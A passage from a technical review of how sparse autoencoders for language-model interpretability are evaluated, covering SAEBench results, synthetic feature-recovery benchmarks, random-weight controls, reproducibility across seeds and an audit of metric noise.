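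The 2024 designs did better than the ReLU design on most tests, but they were often hard to tell apart on anything except reconstruction. Where they did differ, their order could be the reverse of their order on reconstruction. For example, gated SAEs beat p-annealing on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. A design's rank on the sparsity-fidelity frontier was therefore a poor predictor of its rank among the 2024 designs on the other tests.

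No single L0 is best for every test. Low L0 improves autointerp scores, while high L0 improves loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR often peak in between. The strangest result is that TPP scores highest at an L0 above 400, although SCR measures nearly the same thing and usually peaks between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

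The earlier Matryoshka results from Bussmann and colleagues are not independent support, because the experiments used SAEBench's baseline SAEs, and Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers.

### Wider dictionaries

As SAE width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and autointerp scores generally improved for every design, but disentanglement mostly got worse. Absorption rose in all designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. ReLU's SCR also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but its scores were still the lowest.

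Part of the fall in SCR might occur because the test deletes only 20 latents. That is a smaller fraction of a wider SAE, and it may not cover a concept that has split into more pieces. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500, and the fall remained, so the fixed number can't fully explain it. They suspect splitting and absorption contribute, which fits Matryoshka's better results.

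Undertraining is unlikely to be the main reason that wider SAEs scored worse. Every width was trained on the same 500 million tokens, which may have been too few for the wide SAEs. But Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs were trained for much longer, at widths of up to 1 million, and their absorption, SCR and TPP scores also got worse with width. For designs other than Matryoshka, the advice to train the widest SAE that the compute budget allows makes sense for reconstruction but is probably wrong for isolating a concept.

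### A smaller language model

On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results were similar to those on Gemma-2-2B, but the tests that use labelled concepts gave quite different patterns. Matryoshka, for example, lost its advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think the small model represents professions, spelling and demographics too weakly for these tests to work, since an SAE can't isolate a concept such as gender if the model has no clear representation of it.

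This is plausible, and it's a good reason to give more weight to the Gemma results. But the two models also differ in family, training data and activation size, and the study can't separate these from scale. The explanation predicts that Matryoshka's advantage should hold or grow on models larger than Gemma-2-2B, which the comparison of seven designs did not include. (The researchers did test Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, but those were all JumpReLU.)

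### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight results into one number. They argue that any weighting would be arbitrary, because users want different things and the tests differ in scale and noise.

A simple average doesn't avoid the problem, because the winner can depend on whether the scores are rescaled first, and both choices are valid. Suppose SAE A beats SAE B by 0.03 on sparse probing and loses by 0.10 on SCR. B then has the higher average. But if the scores of all the SAEs being compared span a range of 0.04 on sparse probing and 0.20 on SCR, dividing each score by its test's range puts A ahead by 0.75 on sparse probing and behind by 0.50 on SCR, which gives A the higher average.

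Separate scores let users choose an SAE for their own purpose, while an average would hide the differences that matter to that choice. A wide Matryoshka SAE is a reasonable choice for removing a concept from a classifier. BatchTopK is a good first candidate for inserting reconstructions into a model at low L0 with as little damage as possible.

Eight tests, six values of L0 and three widths make 144 possible comparisons on one model, so a new design with no real advantage would probably come first in some of them by luck. A combined score with weights fixed in advance would leave less room for reporting only those wins, even if the weights were somewhat arbitrary. Researchers could get much of the same benefit by naming their main test and L0 range before training, and by publishing all eight results.

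Readers will also combine the scores themselves. Calling Matryoshka best on five of eight tests gives each test equal weight, even though the tests aren't independent. SCR and TPP use the same method of classifiers and deletion, RAVEL is meant to measure the same kind of separation, and absorption is the fault the Matryoshka loss was designed to reduce. Without SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises researchers to avoid, Matryoshka leads on three of the remaining six tests, including sparse probing, where its lead is doubtful.

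## Do good scores show that the real features have been found?

SAEBench's tests compare SAEs with one another, so they can't show whether any SAE has found the language model's own features. Researchers have studied this question using artificial data with known features, and controls in which part of the SAE, or the whole language model, is random. In the artificial tests, SAEs with good reconstruction often missed most of the features. Some random controls scored surprisingly close to normal SAEs on standard tests, but the closest ones could still learn a good deal.

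### Board games

Board games provided an early way to test SAEs against known answers. A model trained on chess games probably keeps track of the board, so researchers can list properties it should represent, such as "there is a knight on f3", and check whether any latent detects them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. That is what we would expect if SAEs pick up what a model has learned.

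The chess result may not carry over to language. Heap and colleagues point out that SAEs rely on features being rare, and that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in games, while a concept like "serendipitous" is rare in text. The list of board properties is also only a guess at what the model represents, so a latent could match a real feature of the model that isn't on the list. Artificial data avoids this problem because researchers build the features into it.

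### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 features, each with its own direction in 768 dimensions. Each activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. About 34 features are active at a time. The most common feature fires on about 40% of samples and the rarest on about 0.05%.

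The features imitate the structure of real concepts. About two thirds of them belong to 128 trees with four levels each. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of a parent fires at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Features across the whole set also have weaker random correlations. Their directions overlap, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

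The standard SAE for this test has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. The benchmark measures recovery in three ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent $j$ with a different feature $i$, chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over them:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert d_j \cdot f_i \rvert$$

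where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction and $f_i$ the feature's direction, both of length one. Uniqueness counts how many different features are the closest match of at least one latent, and divides by the number of latents. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, even though their explained variance was poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on every metric. For most designs, scores hardly varied across the five SAEs trained for each design and L0, so luck can't explain the ranking.

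No design came close to perfect recovery. The best F1 score was about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.97. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its coefficient was above zero. They also tested the probes only on the 4,096 most common features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum standard. If a design fails on data built so that every feature is a straight direction, there is little reason to expect it to work on a language model. A win like Matryoshka's is weaker evidence about real models than a failure would be. The test may also suit that design unusually well, because Matryoshka's first three prefixes have 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, exactly the numbers of features at the first three levels of the trees. But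 Matryoshka also won when the researchers used deeper trees with fewer branches, so the matching sizes are probably not the main reason for its win.

### Matching pursuit

One design in the test has no encoder. A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time. It starts with the activation as the remainder, $r_0 = x$, and repeats two steps:

$$i_t = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{i_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{i_t}$$

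Each round finds the latent whose direction best fits the remainder, then subtracts that latent's contribution and adds the inner product to its coefficient. After $k$ rounds, at most $k$ latents are active.

In the plane example, the ReLU encoder missed the second feature of the activation (1.5, 0.87) and left a squared error of 0.75. Matching pursuit picks the first latent with a coefficient of 1.5, which leaves (0, 0.87). This remainder does overlap with the second direction, so the next round picks the second latent with a coefficient of 0.75, and the error falls to 0.19. Two more rounds bring the coefficients to 1.88 and 0.94, close to the correct 2 and 1.

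Matching pursuit succeeds here because the decoder directions are already correct. In SynthSAEBench, where training had to learn them, matching pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of any design but poor MCC and F1 scores. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 scores fell.

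Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit fits superposition noise, meaning the interference between overlapping features. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Each round reduces the squared error by $(d_{i_t} \cdot r_t)^2$. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with any given remainder, so a single round removes about 5% of the remaining squared error by chance. In 1,536 dimensions, it removes less than 1%. An encoder that searches for these chance matches can reconstruct well with the wrong dictionary.

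A stronger encoder can be both accurate and reproducible. The multi-step SAE that Nelson and colleagues tested achieved this on artificial data, but that data had only 4,096 features in 4,096 dimensions.

### A test with independent features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a simpler structure but packed the features more tightly, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs the correct width and L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

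When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered 3). In a more realistic version, some features were tens of thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

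These numbers are less surprising because the recovered features were mostly the common ones. Given the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance without learning the rarer features. This is still a problem if the purpose is to find a rare but important feature, such as one for deception.

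### Why the two tests favour different designs

Matryoshka came first in one study and was far behind TopK in the other. The studies made very different assumptions about the data.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
| Similarity to the nearest other feature | About 0.15 | About 0.36 |
| Hierarchy and correlation | Yes | No |
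| Width of the SAE | A quarter of the number of features | Equal to the number of features |
| Plain TopK included | No | Yes |
| Best recovery | Matryoshka | TopK |

The hierarchy probably matters most for Matryoshka SAEs. Independent features have no parents or children, so the nested loss has no absorption to prevent, but it still requires small prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct activations using only their own latents.

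Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, show in a controlled setting how much such assumptions can matter. They kept the SAE design fixed and compared two ways of scaling its input, both of which preserved the same information. When they combined the artificial features in one space, the first scaling scored 0.84 for recovery and the second 0.50. When they combined them in a differently stretched space, the scores were 0.48 and 0.84. Nobody knows which assumption is right for a language model.

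But the data can't be the whole explanation. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka had come first, and with 20 active latents it came last. The average similarity between features and their best matches was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Their measure differs slightly because it doesn't require every latent to match a different feature, but that seems unlikely to reverse the order.

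Training is the more likely cause. TopK and BatchTopK are nearly the same design and reconstruct language-model activations about equally well, yet in this rerun TopK explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK only 80%. A gap that large suggests something went wrong in training BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned JumpReLU for artificial data and added a separate loss to revive dead latents in each Matryoshka prefix.

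A third test supports this reading. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and counted a feature as recovered only if the similarity was above 0.95. TopK recovered 84.9%, BatchTopK 84.8% and Matryoshka 83.7%, while JumpReLU recovered none. JumpReLU nearly tied with BatchTopK in SynthSAEBench, so its failure here also seems to be due to its settings.

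The artificial tests therefore don't yet establish which design recovers features best. They show that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, though it can still be useful for ranking designs. In the rerun by Korznikov and colleagues with 20 active latents, the four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on recovery.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Real activations have no planted features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check there. If a score shows that an SAE has learned real features, then an SAE that can't learn them should score much worse. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, and restricted one part of each SAE:

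- With a random decoder, the decoder directions keep their starting values, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- With a random encoder, the encoder directions keep their starting values, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a near-random decoder, which the paper calls "soft-frozen", each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns as usual.

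The table gives the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| | Fully trained | Near-random decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

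On an autointerp test where guessing would score 0.5, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the SAE with a near-random decoder scored 0.88. The SAE with a random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The probing score comes from the random decoder, which does badly on RAVEL, and the RAVEL score comes from the near-random decoder, which does worse on probing.

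### How random is near-random?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $a$ is the starting direction, the decoder direction can become

$$d = 0.8\,a + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $a$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. A near-random latent can turn towards that feature and reach about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of being able to align with a given feature exactly, which is correct, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 has still learned a lot about the feature.

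In the paper's tests with tighter limits, even a small turn from the starting directions accounted for much of the performance. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the SAE explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on RAVEL. It explained 43% and scored 0.56 when the same kind of starting directions could not move.

The random decoder has a different problem as a control, because sparse probing and autointerp ignore the decoder, and this SAE's encoder still learns. It came closest to the trained SAE with JumpReLU, scoring 0.702 on one-latent probing against 0.704. This shows that an encoder can learn useful detectors even when the latents write in random directions, but not that random detectors would do as well. The random encoder is the right control for that, and its score of 0.638 is no better than the 65% that SAEBench gets from raw entries of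 the residual stream.

Using only one latent also favors the baselines, because wide trained SAEs often split a concept across several latents. With five latents, the trained BatchTopK SAE beat every baseline by 5 to 13 points.

Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the SAEs and baselines perform equally. The RAVEL results outside layer 12 are also weak evidence, because every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, and an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 by failing completely to change the target and succeeding completely at leaving everything else alone.

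Despite these objections, the results show that an SAE can score well on RAVEL and autointerp even when its decoder directions are wrong. A near-random latent's similarity to a real feature can hardly exceed about 0.6, which is below the 0.7 that researchers commonly require before they call two latents the same. Its decoder direction is therefore wrong by the usual standard, yet the SAE did as well as a trained one on RAVEL and almost as well on autointerp. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines and report the gap on each test.

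### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They scored descriptions of 100 latents per SAE with fuzzing, the highlighted-token test from the transcoder comparison.

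For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Explained variance was also similar in many cases. But the scores fell to about chance in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

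A random network that gives each word a consistent vector still carries information about which word it received, so an SAE can find latents that fire on a single word and are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, as expected if latents there represent more abstract ideas, while latents in the random models still fired mostly on one or a few tokens.

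These latents really are interpretable, so the autointerp scores aren't wrong. The researchers concede that the SAE may also be describing the random network correctly, because such a network mostly passes on its input. But a high average score can't show that the latents reflect anything the model learned.

Tests that use labelled concepts may separate trained from random networks better than explained variance does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a medical image model, BiomedParse, and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs explained 89 to 94% of the variance for the trained model and 59 to 92% for the random one. But classifiers that used the latents to identify anatomy reached an AUC of at most 0.65 for the random copy, compared with about 0.82 for the best SAE on the trained model.

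Their measure of whether a latent responds consistently to the same organs distinguished the trained networks from the random one less clearly. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 for the random network and from 0.04 to 0.39 for BiomedParse, although DINOv3, a second trained model, scored at least 0.36.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose plain belly becomes striped. They matched latents to human-labelled attributes, then checked whether the right latents switched on and off when the attribute changed. They report that, of the metrics they tried, only their matching and switching scores reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. A wider SAE has more latents that could match an attribute by chance, so they also subtracted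 the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size, a correction that language benchmarks could adopt too.

### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs recovered a model's features, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of each pair one-to-one as closely as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both methods matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

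SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, and SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,072. The share of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. Even with nine on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared latents had lower autointerp scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the second SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find.

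These numbers are much lower than the 94% that Leask and colleagues found on GPT-2 small. Part of the difference comes from the SAEs' design and width. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlap more than TopK SAEs. Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents. Longer training increased the overlap, while allowing more active latents reduced it. TopK SAEs therefore had better reconstruction but less reproducible latents, and the sparsity-fidelity frontier doesn't measure reproducibility.

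The unshared latents may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. They used a looser standard that compares only decoder directions, and found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none.

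The researchers then deleted latents from the reconstruction, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable ones still did far less damage to both explained variance and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Stable latents more often represented phrases and broader meanings.

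The unstable latents also occupied a similar part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs span the same subspace with different sets of directions, much as one can draw the axes of a map at any angle. If so, the SAEs find the same region but not the same individual features. The evidence is suggestive but imprecise, since the shared subspace has an effective size of about 60% of all the dimensions.

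Latents that recur across training runs aren't necessarily correct. The training objective favors absorbing and blending features in every run, so all the runs could produce the same wrong latents.

### Why many solutions fit equally well

Tang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why good reconstruction leaves the features undetermined. Suppose features are so rare that they almost always appear one at a time. An SAE then has zero reconstruction error exactly when, for every feature direction $f$,

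$$f = W_D\,\sigma(W_E f)$$

where $\sigma$ is the rule that decides which latents fire. This equation requires the SAE to return each feature unchanged, but it says nothing about which latents should do the work.

For example, suppose the real features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a ReLU SAE has encoder directions (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) and decoder directions (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78). The first feature activates the two latents at 1 and 0.8, and the decoder turns these back into (1, 0). The SAE also perfectly reconstructs the second feature and any combination of the two with positive strengths. But both latents fire for both features, and each decoder direction is 39 degrees away from the nearest feature.

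This solution uses two latents when one would do, so sparsity would count against it. It would fit a budget of two active latents but not one. The theorem therefore shows why reconstruction alone is not enough, but it is less informative about SAEs with a well-chosen L0. However, sparsity can also favour the wrong answer, as in the earlier examples of blending and absorption.

Training may also fail to reach the best solution. Take the same two features, and suppose one latent fires for both and the other never fires. The active latent's best output is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each feature. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce this error, so training can get stuck there. Tang and colleagues prove that such sticking points exist for a wide range of ways latents can mix features. Different starting weights could lead training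 to different ones, which would help explain why runs disagree. Paulo and Belrose also attribute the disagreement to the many local optima, and suspect that TopK's abrupt switching makes the problem worse.

As evidence for this account, Tang and colleagues report that restarting dead latents during training on Llama 3.1 8B lowered the final loss. That fits the idea that restarting helps training escape a trap, but making use of dead latents should lower the loss under almost any theory. They also fixed some latents at known feature directions, which raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features in their artificial test from 84.9% to 87.6%. The improvement is small, and using the method on a language model would require already knowing some of its features.

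## Are the benchmark scores precise enough to rank designs?

A benchmark can rank two SAEs only if their scores differ by more than the random variation in those scores. In May 2026 Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, published an audit of six of its evaluations: sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, autointerp and RAVEL. The audit measured how noisy the scores are, whether they separate SAEs during training, and whether they agree with the ground truth on synthetic data. Chanin advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. The other four did better, but most still couldn't separate similar SAEs.

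The audit left out absorption, which looks for one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin measured the noise by running every evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents, changing only the random seed. Any spread in the scores therefore comes from the evaluation itself.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
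|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
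| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is the gap that two single scores must exceed before we can be 95% confident that the SAEs differ. If $s$ is the standard deviation, then

$$\text{smallest reliable difference} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

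The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for variation in both scores. The 2.78 comes from the *t*-distribution and replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For one-latent probing, 3.93 × 0.009 is 0.035, so single-run scores of 0.72 for one SAE and 0.74 for another don't show which is better.

Averaging several runs per SAE helps, but less than the audit states. The audit gives a multiplier of about 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, but its own formula gives 2.3 and 1.5. With the formula's multipliers, a difference in one-latent probing would have to be at least 0.020 to be reliable with three runs, or 0.013 with five.

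At SAEBench's main setting of 20 deleted latents, TPP's mean was 0.045 and its standard deviation was 0.016, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.063, which is larger than the mean. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores are both noisy, but their average varies little. Their errors must therefore nearly cancel, because edits that change the target more often also disturb more of what they should leave alone.

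These thresholds are rules of thumb. On three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the one-latent probing score was 0.003 to 0.006, which would lower the threshold to between 0.012 and 0.024.

### Variation between training runs

The noise test can show that one trained SAE scores higher than another, but not that its design is better. Two SAEs of the same design also differ if they start from different random weights, and the 3.93 rule above doesn't account for that variation.

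*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with five training runs for each setting. The standard deviation across runs was 0.001 to 0.004 on one-latent sae-probes and 0.002 to 0.009 on RAVEL. By the same rule, the smallest reliable difference on RAVEL is 0.008 to 0.035, compared with 0.004 in the table. These SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, and longer training might make runs more alike. Even so, a RAVEL gap of 0.01 between one SAE of each design is weak evidence that one design is better.

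### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin trained four SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 1.5 billion tokens, and scored them at 27 points during training. Two were BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. Sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL's final score all rose, as did reconstruction quality.

With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP fell as training continued, and TPP lost between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens, depending on the SAE. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the test deleted ten or fewer latents and fell for all four when it deleted 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at 20 latents and even at ten, the audit's standard setting. A researcher who took these scores at face value would stop training early.

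The scores could be falling because the SAE gets worse at isolating concepts even as its reconstruction improves, though Chanin takes the drop as proof that the metrics are wrong. If BatchTopK latents split and absorb one another more as training goes on, SCR should fall. This explanation fits the results at 20 latents fairly well, since SCR fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens for both BatchTopK SAEs and rose by 0.008 for the Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents. It fits the results at 500 latents less well, because the Matryoshka scores fall there too.

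The audit also compares the differences between the four SAEs' scores with how much each score fluctuates between checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means that the differences are no larger than the fluctuations.

| Metric | Ratio of differences to jitter |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error, explained variance | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents deleted | 3.5 to 3.9 |
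| RAVEL, final score | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| TPP, 5 or 10 latents deleted | 1.1 to 1.6 |

SCR does better here than RAVEL or autointerp, both of which Chanin recommends keeping, so imprecision isn't the main argument against it.

The four SAEs differ in L0 as well as in design, so a high ratio also doesn't show that a metric can tell designs apart. On sae-probes, L0 may well affect scores more than design does. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, one-latent accuracy for Gemma Scope SAEs of width 65,536 rose from 0.750 at an L0 of 38 to 0.765 at an L0 of 72. In the same paper, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of that width differed by about 0.002.

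### Four nearly identical designs

Papers on new designs often compare small changes, such as a different setting in the training loss. Chanin imitated this with four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differ only in the number of prefix sizes randomly drawn at each training step, from one to four. Each variant had three training runs of 300 million tokens each, for a total of 12 SAEs.

The audit splits the variation in each of 34 metrics into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and changes between checkpoints within a run. A metric counts as reliable if differences between variants account for more than 20% of the total. In a simulation with pure noise, they exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. Seven metrics passed, and the table shows them with three that failed.

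| Metric | Variants | Training runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that are alive | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Mean squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, final score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| sae-probes, five latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 10% | 13% | 77% |
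| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Chanin groups the first four as reconstruction metrics, although the first only counts live latents and the other three measure almost the same thing. Only sae-probes and RAVEL test latent quality, and RAVEL may not belong on the list. Differences between training runs account for as much of the variation in RAVEL scores as differences between variants do, and the variant rankings from different runs had an average correlation of only 0.20. The simulation behind the 20% cutoff also treats every checkpoint as independent, but checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so chance can produce a larger share than the simulation suggests.

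Each of the three runs had a different winner on nine of the 34 metrics, including one-latent sparse probing and SCR with ten latents deleted. But according to the audit, picking winners at random would produce the same result on about 13 metrics.

The audit also measures how well the metrics agree, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two metrics rank the SAEs in the same order and averages 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation between metrics was +0.44 for the four quite different SAEs in the training test and +0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. For the Matryoshka variants, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten was −0.4. With only four SAEs to rank, any single correlation is very rough. The averages are more informative, although many of the metrics are the same test at different settings, which should raise agreement.

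The four variants may be about equally good, in which case a sound metric should fail to separate them. We can't rule this out, because nobody knows which variant is best. The variants aren't identical, since reconstruction error ranked them in the same order in every run, with one prefix size best and four worst. But we would expect that order if more nesting makes reconstruction somewhat worse, and it needn't match the order of latent quality. On five-latent sae-probes, the variant with two prefix sizes scored best in every run.

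### Checking the scores against known features

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 levels, on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data with 16,384 planted features. The audit adapts sparse probing, SCR and TPP to this data by replacing questions about professions with questions such as "is feature 1,347 active?" Autointerp and RAVEL need real text, so they could not be included in this test.

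The table gives the rank correlation between each score and two measures of how well an SAE recovers the planted features. MCC measures how closely decoder directions match the planted ones, and F1 measures how well latents detect when those features are present. The features tested are among the 4,096 most common, which the SAEs have enough latents to represent.

| Evaluation | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
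|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing scores track ground-truth MCC fairly well and ground-truth F1 less well, probably because the probe's classifier can ignore a latent's weak, spurious firings. This is a reason to compare probing scores only between SAEs with similar L0. Probing accuracy also saturates. With 16 latents, it was over 99% for nearly every SAE, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

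TPP with ten latents deleted has no correlation with MCC. The correlation was higher (+0.42) for features too rare to have their own latents in the SAEs, where a good test should show none. Chanin suspects that TPP picks up some kind of mixing between common and rare features.

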